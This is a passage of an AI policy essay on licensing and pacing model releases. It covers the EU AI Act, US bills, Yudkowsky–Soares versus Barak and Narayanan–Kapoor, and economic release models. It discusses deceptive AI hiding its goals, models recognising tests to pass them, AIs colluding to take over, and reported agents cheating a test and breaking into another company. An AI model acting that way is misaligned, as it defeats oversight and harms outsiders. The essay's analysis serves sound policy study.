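The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models anywhere in the bloc. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, could pose risks to society as a whole. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents, but it does not need permission to release the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, run its own tests and require developers to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine developers up to 3 percent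 of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and they can challenge the decision in court.

The Next Web contrasted this with Trump's order, which carries no penalties, and expected full enforcement of the Act in August. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027 or later. The rules for general-purpose models are closer to American car regulation, which relies on self-certification and recalls, than to European car regulation. That approach suits faults the maker can correct centrally, but offers less protection against a model whose files are already public.

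Technology companies have asked Congress to replace the state laws with one national rulebook. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimates that this would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, a figure that depends on the association's own assumptions. Complying with many different laws does cost companies money, but a weak national rule that overrode stronger state laws would remove existing protections. Opinion in Congress has moved against the companies. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override a stronger state law, although the original FRONTIER Act would have blocked new state requirements on audits and incident reports.

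Any of these bills will probably need Republican votes. The Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But Trump has dismissed calls for strong regulation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. If every member voted, supporters would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The SAFE draft has one Republican sponsor. Even if Congress passed it immediately, most of its rules would start 18 months later, a longer period than GPT-5 had been out as of December 2026.

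## When learning from release works, and whether AI fits

Whether AI models need a licence depends partly on how well companies could correct a dangerous model after releasing it. The table compares the technologies covered so far on the features that affect correction. Correction can't undo deaths, so the third column shows only whether the harm would stop if people stopped using the product.

| Technology | Worst single failure | Does harm stop when use stops? | Feedback from failures | One unit or all copies? | Can the maker recall it? | Who bears the harm? |
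|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | A crash that kills hundreds | Yes | Fast, and clear once investigators find the cause | Crashes come one at a time, even if every aircraft shares the fault | Yes, and regulators can ground a type within a day | Mostly passengers and crew |
| Missiles | An accidental nuclear explosion | Perhaps not, if it starts a war | Fast, but from few tests | One at a time | Before launch, but not in flight | Crews, and potentially whole cities |
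| Cars | A crash that kills a few people | Yes | Slow without crash statistics | One at a time, even if a whole model shares the defect | Yes, but owners leave about a quarter unrepaired | Occupants and other road users |
| Medicines | A drug that injures thousands before doctors notice | Mostly, though injuries may last | Fast for strange illnesses, slow for common ones | Every dose carries the risk, but only some patients suffer | Yes | Patients, and sometimes their children |
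| Self-driving cars | A crash that kills a few people, or one fault across a fleet | Yes | Fast for injuries, slow for deaths | Possibly the whole fleet | Yes, often by changing the software | Passengers and other road users |
| Chatbots | A user's death, or expert help for an attacker | Mostly | Fast for faults that everyone meets, slow for rare or private ones | All copies | Within about a day, if the company hosts the model | Users, and people they harm |
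| AI agents | Unknown (so far, break-ins at other companies) | Not always, because stolen data stays stolen | Detailed records, which staff may miss or misread | Many copies, which can work together | Only while the company controls the computers | Often outsiders who never agreed to take part |

### What makes correction possible

The harm that a fault does before anyone corrects it is roughly

harm per day × (days to notice + days to decide + days to fix)

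A fault in every copy of a product may be tolerable if people can notice and fix it quickly. OpenAI's sycophantic update reached ChatGPT users everywhere but lasted only days. Takata's air-bag inflators killed people for years, even though they seldom exploded.

Harm takes longest to notice when it looks like something ordinary, as the heart attacks from Vioxx did. Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019), in *Variability*, describe a related difficulty that safety engineers call the denominator problem. When investigators trace a car crash to a defect, tens of thousands of other cars often have the same defect but have not crashed. To learn how much the defect matters, investigators need to know how common it is both among cars that crashed and among cars that did not.

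Good feedback and an easy recall are not enough if nobody acts, as the second 737 MAX crash showed. By contrast, American regulators did ban most uses of DDT after a long delay. They could still act that late because the pesticide never weakened their power to ban it.

The formula leaves out two conditions. First, people must still be able to correct the problem after a failure. That is possible after a plane crash but might not be after a nuclear war. Second, each new version must be similar enough to the last for the lessons to apply, which was usually true of airliners but not of the first intercontinental missiles.

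### Chatbots and agents so far

A chatbot that runs on its maker's computers meets most of these conditions. The maker can replace it for everyone at once. The maker can also keep records of ordinary conversations as well as harmful ones, so it could solve the denominator problem far more easily than a carmaker could. Chatbots fit the conditions least well when harm happens in private. Fifteen months passed between GPT-4o's launch and OpenAI's admission that its safeguards could deteriorate in long conversations.

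Agents meet fewer of the conditions for learning from release. Hundreds of copies can work together, and they may harm companies that never bought the product. Even so, the attack on Hugging Face did only modest damage, and OpenAI was able to change its methods afterwards. Trial and error has therefore worked for AI so far, though slowly and with some harm to outsiders. It is less clear whether it would work for a system that could prevent people from correcting it.

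### No second try

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that learning from release would not work for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task. They claim that if anyone builds it with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI into two periods, Before and After. Before, an AI cannot kill everyone and cannot stop people from changing its goals. After, it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. Their argument about testing has four steps:

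1. Researchers can safely test only the weaker AI from Before, because nobody would survive a failed test of the stronger one.
2. A weaker AI that reasons well will see that it cannot win, so it has a reason to behave whatever its goals are.
3. A stronger AI that can win no longer has that reason.
4. The methods that kept the weaker AI safe therefore have to work the first time in a situation that nobody has tested.

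The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares this to choosing a national dictator by first making a colleague the pretend dictator of a town. The townspeople can still refuse to give him the real job, so he has a strong reason to behave well during the trial. Commenters quote the passage under *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, a critical response to the book.

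Yudkowsky develops the argument in the essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, using space probes as examples. Engineers designed the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates after it reached Mars. In 1982 they sent one to protect its battery, but it overwrote the software that aimed the antenna. They permanently lost contact with the lander, so they couldn't send a correction.

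NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best explanation is that fuel and oxidiser leaked past a valve during 11 months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth could not reproduce those conditions exactly. Yudkowsky points out that NASA's engineers understood the physics of their probe far better than anyone understands what happens inside a language model.

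His claim is about the project as a whole. It doesn't imply that every mistake with a superintelligence would be fatal, or that weaker models teach researchers nothing. In 1940, France could lose some of its many engagements and still stop the invasion, but it had only one chance to stop it. Similarly, a company may recover from hundreds of failures with weaker models and still have only one chance with the model that could overpower it.

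### How much carries over

This argument shows that a particular failure would be final, but not how likely it is. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates finality from likelihood in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water has only one chance to be right that it contains no deadly poison, but they needn't worry, because the water is almost certainly safe. People have also succeeded at hard things on the first attempt, such as landing astronauts on the moon, after practising in less dangerous conditions that were similar enough to teach them what they needed.

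The dispute is largely about how similar the new conditions are to the tested ones. A commenter under the critical response to the book pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, although nobody has tested it there. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's discovery that it could win would change its behaviour much more than moving to another country changes a machine's. Another commenter, replying to *Irretrievability*, said the disagreement was about how much would carry over, and thought the essay's general arguments could not settle that. That seems right. The space probes show that careful engineers can miss something important, but they do not give a failure rate for AI.

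Carlsmith also asks whether the dangerous situation has to arise at all. He distinguishes several ways in which AI could become able to disempower humanity:

- One AI might be able to do it alone. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system.
- Several AIs might be able to do it together. This is harder to prevent, because people would probably rely on some AIs to guard against others, and the guards might join in.
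- Many AIs might seize power separately, without any agreement. If they did so over a long period, people would have time to notice and stop each one. If they did so within a few days, perhaps because one attempt encouraged the rest, there might be no time.

The Hugging Face attack makes cooperation between AIs seem more plausible than it did when Carlsmith wrote. The agents were only trying to pass a test, which is far from seizing power, but people designing safety plans should not assume that one copy of a model will report another.

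Reviewers mostly objected to the book's confidence. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* agreed that a superintelligence with no particular wish for people to live happily could probably kill everyone, but thought Yudkowsky and Soares had not adequately defended their other assumptions. Lawfare listed three questions the book leaves open: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether a hostile AI would win, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

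### Many small steps

The case for continuity rests on the last of those questions. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who was working on AI safety at OpenAI, made that case in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. His main objection is that the book draws a sharp line between present AI and superintelligence, where he sees gradual growth. AI systems overtake people at different skills at different times, so he expects no single moment when they become superhuman. He argues that defenders will have better AI too. If a tendency to deceive people grows from one model to the next, he expects harmful incidents to reveal it long before a model could kill everyone.

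Barak's prediction would fail only if an early model developed secret goals, cared about nothing short of taking over the world, and waited for a later model to do it. He considers this very unlikely. He accepts that people could see the warnings and explain them away, but in that case humanity would have had many chances and wasted them all. He also accepts that AI systems could cause human extinction if they ran much of the world's infrastructure and all turned malicious at once.

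One commenter replied with a scenario in which AIs become able to hide their intentions reliably at one level of ability, but become able to take over only at a much higher level. Researchers could then catch and study deceptive AIs only below the lower level, and the ones they caught would be those that were bad at hiding. The researchers' methods would still have to work all the way up to the higher level. This gap would exist even if progress were perfectly smooth.

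The incidents of 2026 support part of Barak's case. Agents violated rules in small ways before they broke into another company, and they left long written records of their actions. But open cheating on a test is little evidence about whether another model might be patiently deceiving people, since a successful deceiver would leave no such record. The incidents are also little evidence that people will act on early warnings.

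Small steps help only if people learn faster than the steps accumulate. Barak cited METR's measurements, which showed the length of task that AI models can complete growing about fourfold a year. By June 2026 Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months, which is eightfold a year. At that rate, if a company releases a model every two months, each can handle tasks about 40 percent longer than the last, a fairly small step. If a fault takes ten weeks to understand, as the one behind the Hugging Face attack did, the newest models by then could handle tasks about 50 percent longer. If it takes 15 months, as GPT-4o's fault in long conversations did, they could handle tasks about 13 times as long. Task length is only a rough guide to danger, but lessons that arrive so late may concern a very different kind of system from the ones then in use.

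A longer period with nearly human-level AI would help. A commenter on *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's position, guessed that three years of work with such systems before they became clearly superintelligent would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. The guess illustrates why the speed of progress matters even to people who take the danger seriously.

### When a model recognises a test

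An AI model could pass its tests the way Volkswagen's diesel cars did, by recognising when it was being tested and behaving better, even if nobody had programmed it to do so.

The rule of three shows how much this would weaken a clean record. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability r when it takes a task to be real, always behaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a fraction d of the tests. Its failure rate in testing is then r × (1 − d), so n tests without a failure show only that

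r × (1 − d) < 3/n

r < 3/(n × (1 − d))

If a model passes 3,000 tests without recognising any of them as tests, its true failure rate is below 0.1 percent. That upper limit rises to 1 percent if the model recognises 90 percent of the tests, and to 10 percent if it recognises 99 percent. If it recognises all of them, the tests put no limit on how often it misbehaves in real use.

One of the better arguments for gradual release is that a model doing real work for real customers is not in a test, so its behaviour is evidence that no laboratory can supply. However, ordinary work doesn't give a model the chance to overpower its makers, so years of good behaviour at such work would not show what it would do with that chance. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars, which doesn't reveal whether they would steal a billion, because a sensible thief would return the ten.

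Researchers could instead try to deceive the model with a false opportunity that looks real, or examine its internal workings for signs of bad intentions. The book's supplement accepts that both might help. But each depends on a theory of how the model thinks, and that theory would be untested on anything as capable as a superintelligence.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of AI as a separate species that might escape human control. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They offer this view as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat it.

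Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will change the economy slowly, because a new ability has little effect until companies build products around it, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. In slides on the same thesis, Narayanan gives the timescale as decades. They also expect people and organisations to stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI, according to a summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. If they are right, the conditions for learning from release should hold for a long time, since the organisations that use AI can limit what it may do and correct it when it fails.

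Like Wildavsky, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor advise relying mainly on resilience, in this case to misuse and accidents. In "AI as Normal Technology," an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

Kapoor and Narayanan refined the argument in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their economic case but not their view of the risks. He thought AI was abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee, which could justify stopping companies from releasing some models. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that their confidence about misuse depended on whether attackers or defenders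 gain more from a new ability, and on how well society prepares. It had never depended on slow adoption, they said, since a criminal doesn't have to reorganise a company before using a new tool.

Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens companies that did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. The emergency controls on Claude Fable 5, which came a few weeks later, had all three. But Kapoor and Narayanan regard voluntary testing before release as a mild measure that could give defenders useful time, so they are closer to supporters of staged release than the title of their first essay suggests.

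One of their critics, the Substack writer oliviahelens, objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that a technology can spread gradually and still be unlike any earlier one. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 458* that AI cannot be treated as normal if it advances as far as he expects. Clark knows the technology well, but his company benefits if people believe it is powerful.

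The Hugging Face attack, two months after the May essay, exposes a gap in the claim that control lies in deployment, because nobody had deployed the model that carried it out. Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that this was an ordinary security failure with ordinary remedies, which is largely true of what went wrong in July. But slow adoption by customers does not protect against a model that is dangerous to its own developer.

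Resilience also has limits as a reason to accept risk. Ale and colleagues argue that a society able to rebuild a collapsed bridge still shouldn't accept a bridge that is likely to fall. Resilience is a good reason to tolerate failures that are small or hard to prevent, but it doesn't help with a failure that would leave nobody to rebuild.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download and run it. This helps researchers, small companies and people who don't want to send private data to a large company. But the maker loses most of the ways it could correct a hosted chatbot, because it cannot replace the downloaded copies, see how people use them or cut off a criminal. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. OpenAI says that before developers share a model's weights, they should consider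 how a malicious person might modify it.

The safety-first approach therefore suits the decision to publish a dangerous model's weights, because nobody can undo publication. A developer could sensibly host the model first, learn from its use, and publish the weights only later. Hosted use would not reveal everything because the safeguards would still be on, so the developer would also need to test the model without them.

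One developer's caution has a limited effect if others soon publish something similar. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects the dangers of today's most advanced models to come eventually from open models on ordinary home computers, unless governments intervene. Kapoor and Narayanan are pessimistic about restricting AI. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international inspectorate and decades of diplomacy, and it worked partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent material, and they think rival states can match the best models within months.

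Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She takes the possibility of rapid progress and catastrophic misuse seriously, but thinks a strict effort to keep powerful models out of most people's hands would fail and damage freedom. The case for resilience thus doesn't depend on AI being a normal technology. If dangerous abilities will spread anyway, the months before they do are valuable mainly for preparing, such as by repairing software and improving defences against disease.

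### Rivals and the cost of waiting

Competition limits how much one careful company can achieve. Suppose its rivals would release an equally dangerous model six months after it could. If the company alone waits two years, it delays the danger by at most six months and gives up its lead. Critics of slowing down make the same argument about countries, and oliviahelens warns the West against slowing its defences while its adversaries improve their means of attack.

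The risk of losing ground to competitors is a serious objection to one company waiting alone, but a much weaker one to rules that every company has to follow. Drug companies compete fiercely, yet none falls behind by running trials, because its competitors must run them too. AI companies in one country could accept a common rule in the same way. They would still have foreign rivals, and an agreement with those rivals would need a way to check that they kept it.

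The objection also holds only if winning the race is worth something. It may be when the danger is correctable, since the leading company can set higher standards and fix its faults as they appear. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, nobody gains by building it first, and a company that says it must race because others will is only choosing who causes the disaster. People who consider that outcome unlikely think slowing down would give up a valuable lead for little benefit. Much of the disagreement about racing therefore comes from different views on whether there would be a chance to try again after a failure.

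In a paper on national competition, RAND suggests that safety can be a competitive advantage. It describes five related races, including one to develop advanced AI and another to manage its dangers, and argues that what matters is the benefit a country keeps after subtracting the harm from accidents and misuse. This argument is persuasive for ordinary harm, which falls largely on the careless country, but less so for a catastrophe that crosses borders.

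*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes limiting the downsides of waiting by slowing only the development work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, such as the riskiest efforts to automate AI research. Developers could move people and computers to safer work in the meantime. The paper expresses uncertainty about whether the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks, particularly if governments carried out the policy badly.

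### What would change minds

Barak complains that no result from present models seems able to change Yudkowsky and Soares's minds, because they can dismiss any such result as evidence from Before. One commenter who shares their worry answered that developers should first get failures close to zero on tasks their models can already do safely. That would mean models almost never lie in their written reasoning, delete a customer's code or worsen a user's psychosis. The commenter would also accept a full explanation of how the smallest version of GPT-2 works. The commenter said that either achievement would raise their expectations but probably not reverse their overall view.

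Another commenter warned that researchers who aim for a score of zero may improve the score without solving the problem. Successful predictions would be harder to fake. Before training a much more capable model, developers could publish which safeguards they expect to fail and how, and outsiders could then check. If the predictions held across several large jumps in ability, that would be good evidence that lessons carry over, while repeated surprises would support Yudkowsky and Soares.

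Barak expects dangerous tendencies to show up gradually and in public view. He should lose confidence in this if researchers find that a model hid its goals through months of real use, or if a safety method that worked on every earlier model suddenly fails on the next. A serious disaster without smaller ones before it would be even stronger evidence against his view.

Narayanan and Kapoor say they have tried to make predictions that can show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they reject judging this by single products, and they found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 in 2025 had won them supporters. Trends over several years would be a fairer test. Their view would be seriously weakened if hospitals, banks and power companies were letting AI agents make important decisions unchecked within a few years, or if attackers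 kept gaining more from new models than defenders did. It would gain support if organisations kept supervising their agents and serious incidents became rarer as the agents became more capable.

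## Economic models of how fast to release

Companies and governments have to decide when to release AI models before anyone knows how dangerous the models are. Economists have tried to calculate the best release speed given that uncertainty. Their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover a danger and whether they can undo the harm.

### The value of a year's wait

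Suppose a new technology will bring a benefit B every year if it is benign. There is a probability p that it is dangerous, in which case releasing it causes an irreversible loss D. Researchers will know which it is in a year, whether or not anyone uses it. If the technology is benign, waiting gives up one year's benefit. If it is dangerous, waiting avoids the whole loss. Waiting is therefore better when

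pD > (1 − p)B

At p = 1 percent, waiting is justified only if D exceeds 99B, so a loss worth 200 years of benefit would justify the wait but a loss worth 50 years would not. Montazerhodjat and Lo's formula for drug trials also weighs false approvals against false rejections, but it sets a standard of evidence rather than a release date.

The answer changes if only use can reveal the danger, because we then learn nothing by waiting a year. The choice is between releasing the technology and never releasing it. If it would stay useful for 30 years, never releasing it gives up 30B, compared with B for a one-year wait. At p = 1 percent, never releasing it is right only if D exceeds 2,970B.

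A small release may be better than either full release or refusal. Suppose that giving the technology to 1 percent of users for a year would reveal the danger, and that benefits and losses are both proportional to the number of users. This trial is better than full release if D is above 99B, and better than refusal unless D exceeds about 287,000B. However, a trial doesn't give this protection if a single copy can do all the damage.

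The right choice also depends on whether the harm stops when people withdraw the technology. Suppose again that researchers can learn whether the technology is dangerous by waiting a year, and that a dangerous version would do harm worth 10B a year. If the harm would continue for 30 years whatever anyone did, the loss would be 300B and waiting would be right. If people would withdraw the technology after a year and the harm would then stop, the loss would be only 10B and immediate release would be right.

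### When waiting teaches

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023; journal version 2024) presents a model centered on learning by waiting. Every industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may eventually lead to a disaster, such as widespread misuse. A disaster would damage the industries using the new technology, and some could not switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, and they learn equally fast however many industries have switched.

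An industry should switch when

this year's gain > chance of disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being stuck

In their example, people initially see a 20 percent chance that the new technology will prove disastrous, in which case they expect the disaster to take 20 years on average to arrive. Under their updating formula, that probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. The industries with the least potential for harm should switch to the new technology first, and the rest should follow at an increasing pace as the probability falls. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years.

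If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for this surprising result. First, a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster. Second, when benefits grow quickly, most of their value lies far in the future, so a short delay loses relatively little of it.

The result depends heavily on the discount rate, which is how much less people value a benefit for each year they wait for it. At the 4 percent rate Acemoglu and Lensman use, damage that grows by 3.8 percent a year adds up to 500 times its first-year value, compared with 71 times for damage that grows by 2.6 percent. At 5 percent, their equations give full adoption after about 31 years for the faster-improving technology and 36 for the slower one, which reverses the order. The case for starting slowly still holds, but the 40- and 60-year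 figures are poor guides to any real technology.

Companies left to themselves would switch to the new technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use in each industry according to the harm it could do there. If a regulator can't set such precise taxes, it could keep the technology out of the industries with the most potential for harm until a set date.

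### When use teaches

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changed the assumption about learning. In his two-period model, a danger can show up only if people use the technology, and wider use makes it more likely to show up in time. Kalra and Groves made a similar assumption about self-driving cars.

Suppose use brings a benefit of 1 in each period, a dangerous version also does damage of 5, and the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. Without learning, release is worthwhile only if the probability of danger, p, is below 20 percent. Now suppose full release reveals the truth and the regulator can withdraw the technology. Release is then worthwhile if

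1 − 5p + 0.9(1 − p) > 0

p < 0.32

The regulator should accept a probability of danger of up to 32 percent. Between 20 and 32 percent, it expects a loss in the first period, but the information it gains is worth more than that loss.

With the same numbers, the regulator should be more cautious if nobody can reverse the release. In the model, it should release the technology to everyone only when p is below about 12 percent. When p is 20 percent, it should release the technology to half of the potential users, which gives an even chance of exposing a danger and leaves only half of them stuck with it. When p is above about 23 percent, it shouldn't release the technology at all.

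The table gives the general results, comparing the best first-period release with the best one if nobody could learn anything.

| Source of learning | If release is reversible | If release is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Release faster | Slower if the regulator was inclined to release, and sometimes faster if it was not |
| Waiting | No change | Slower if the regulator was inclined to release, otherwise no change |

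Gans's model and Acemoglu and Lensman's both allow for irreversible adoption, but their advice differs because they make different assumptions about whether use speeds up learning. If it doesn't, early use adds to the possible damage without revealing anything new. If learning comes only from use, a regulator who delays release learns nothing by waiting.

OpenAI learned from real use how people misused GPT-3, but it could probably have found GPT-4o's sycophancy by testing for it before release. Gans expects laboratory testing to work best for products that behave the same way after release, and less well where people change their behaviour in response, as students may when a chatbot can write their essays.

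### An adjustable speed limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a company that learns both from scaling up a technology and from the passage of time. In each period the company decides how much further to develop or deploy the technology, and it can't reverse what it has already done. It knows at least as much as the regulator, but it tends to go too fast because it bears less of the harm or takes more of the gains than other people do.

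Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, with no penalty for going more slowly. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in control and had only its own information. It raises the cap faster when new evidence is reassuring and holds it steady when the evidence is worrying.

A company that has learned nothing extra will expand up to the cap, which is what the regulator would have chosen. A company that stops short must have learned something worrying enough to deter even a company that cares too little about harm, so society also benefits from its restraint. On average, the result is therefore at least as good as the regulator could achieve alone, whatever the company knows. No other policy guarantees more, and among policies with the same guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never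 have a good reason to abandon partway through.

A tax on development does not give this protection, unlike a hard cap, which stops a company regardless of its confidence. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) describes a company that becomes a little more confident each time it expands without a disaster, and is always just confident enough to pay the tax and continue. If disasters are rare and extreme, their absence so far is weak evidence of safety, and the expected harm can grow without limit.

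The guarantee depends on how much the regulator knows. A regulator that badly underestimates the danger will set the cap too high, and a company that makes the same mistake will expand up to it. The regulator also has to measure scale, and the easiest measure, the number of computing operations, is only a rough guide to capability.

### Safety research against a deadline

A slower pace also gives people time to make a technology safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studied how much time that would take under proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In August 2026 the project suggested four ways to pace the leading companies:

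- A temporary pause in improving the most capable models, with all computing power serving customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, such as 70 and 25 percent.
- A delay, such as nine months, before a company uses a new model in its own AI research.
- A limit on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, with outside assessors estimating the risk.

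Gan combines a risk limit with a deadline. Slowing down too much could let a foreign rival take the lead, so no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late. The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months.

The catastrophe in question is an irreversible loss of human control. Its rate in any month is

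(danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the danger, because e^(−0.69) is about one half.

Gan's limit is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Running the final model without any safety knowledge would be about 57 times as dangerous as that limit allows. The company therefore needs S to reach log(57), or about 4.05, which means halving the danger 5.8 times. If it devotes all its computing power to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so it needs at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the extra 12.

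This leaves only a little room for error. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 divided by 30), no policy can satisfy both the limit and the deadline. The actual threshold is somewhat higher, because the company also needs computing power to develop the models.

In Gan's main plan, the company does only safety research for the first year. Its computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples by the end of that year. The company can then follow its original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. Customers get nothing until month 30. The plan works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. A cheaper version shortens the first stage and keeps serving some customers during the second.

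| Plan | Productivity of safety research | Risk of catastrophe | Value of services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As assumed | 75% | None |
| 12 months of safety research first | 69% of what Gan assumes | 8% | 13% |
| 12 months of safety research first | As assumed | 2% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety research first | As assumed | 8% | 4.1% |

The plans would be harder to accept than the five-year figures suggest. Over the first two years, customers would lose all of the services' value under the 12-month plan in the table and about half of it under the 7.5-month plan.

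The 75 percent risk, the 18 months and the 12-month lead are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. The project also judged that strict outside assessment would reduce the risk to about 40 percent. Gan treated that regime as a 12-month pause and worked backwards to find how productive safety research would have to be. The 8 percent follows only if the 75 percent and the other assumptions are right. Gan points out that other people's estimates are much lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers have given medians of 5 to 10 percent.

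Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. If the research were half as productive as Gan assumes, staying within the risk limit would take 25 months of delay instead of 12, and if it were a quarter as productive, 52 months. Amodei's case for an extra year or two depends on the same unmeasured effect.

Slowing down could increase the danger if safety research achieved nothing. In Gan's model, reserving computing power for customers and safety research would then raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would spend longer running dangerous models. Delaying the use of new models in research would raise it by 16.8 points. A year's pause at the start would lower the risk by 4.7 points, but only because computing power would keep growing during the pause, so the company would pass through the dangerous stages faster afterward.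 This result offers little reassurance, because Gan assumes that rushing does not make each advance more dangerous.

A monthly limit can also allow a high total risk. If the danger stayed at Gan's limit for all 30 months, the total risk would be 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed. The plans in the table have a lower total risk because the danger stays well below the limit most of the time.

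### The cost of delay to people now alive

Gan measures the harm of delay by the services lost, but delay might also lead to deaths if superintelligence could cure the diseases that will otherwise kill people now alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He considers only the interests of existing people and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

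A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a woman expects to live another 40 years, or 1,000 if superintelligence goes well. If she cares only about the expected number of years, she should accept any risk of immediate death below 96 percent.

But she may still want to wait. About 0.8 percent of the world's people die each year. If launching now carries a 20 percent risk, a year's delay helps the average person if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.65 percentage points. Gan's 12-month plan lowers it by far more than that, so anyone who accepts Gan's figures should want the delay even if they ignore future generations. Older people need a larger reduction to justify waiting. A 20-year-old with a 0.1 percent chance of dying this year needs about 0.08 points, while an 80-year-old with a 5 percent chance needs about four.

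Under many assumptions, Bostrom advises moving quickly until AI is nearly ready and then pausing briefly before full deployment. A late pause lets researchers study the system they are worried about. Gan tested a similar idea and found that the best time for a 12-month pause was usually at or near the start. Waiting until about month nine was better only if stronger models made safety research three times as productive and half of the earlier knowledge went out of date. Even then, the risk was 27 percent instead of 30. A late pause also requires a company to hold a very capable model safely, which OpenAI failed to do with the one that attacked Hugging Face.

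The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cautions that it leaves out the case for minimising existential risk from an impersonal point of view, and that other factors matter too. Counting future generations would favour much more caution, because extinction would prevent all of their lives while a delay of a few years would do them little harm. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's emphasis on existing people does not persuade Haggstrom, who is 58 and worries about dying in an AI catastrophe before 65.

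Damon Binder's earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity to accept, and that selfish decision-makers should accept more. Better safety methods might therefore lead them to launch sooner, which would offset some of the safety gain.

### Giving defenders a model first

A developer can also vary who gets a model first. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, modelled this for AI that finds software flaws. An attacker has to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. A defender has to find the flaw, write, test and release a fix, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it.

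In the model, each side's weekly chance of completing each step depends on the AI it uses. These chances imply that, with Claude Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about seven weeks on average to prepare an attack on a single flaw, while a defender needs about 10 to send out a repair. An attacker who has only its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, needs about 12. Defenders are therefore ahead if they get Mythos Preview first, but behind if both sides get it at once or neither does.

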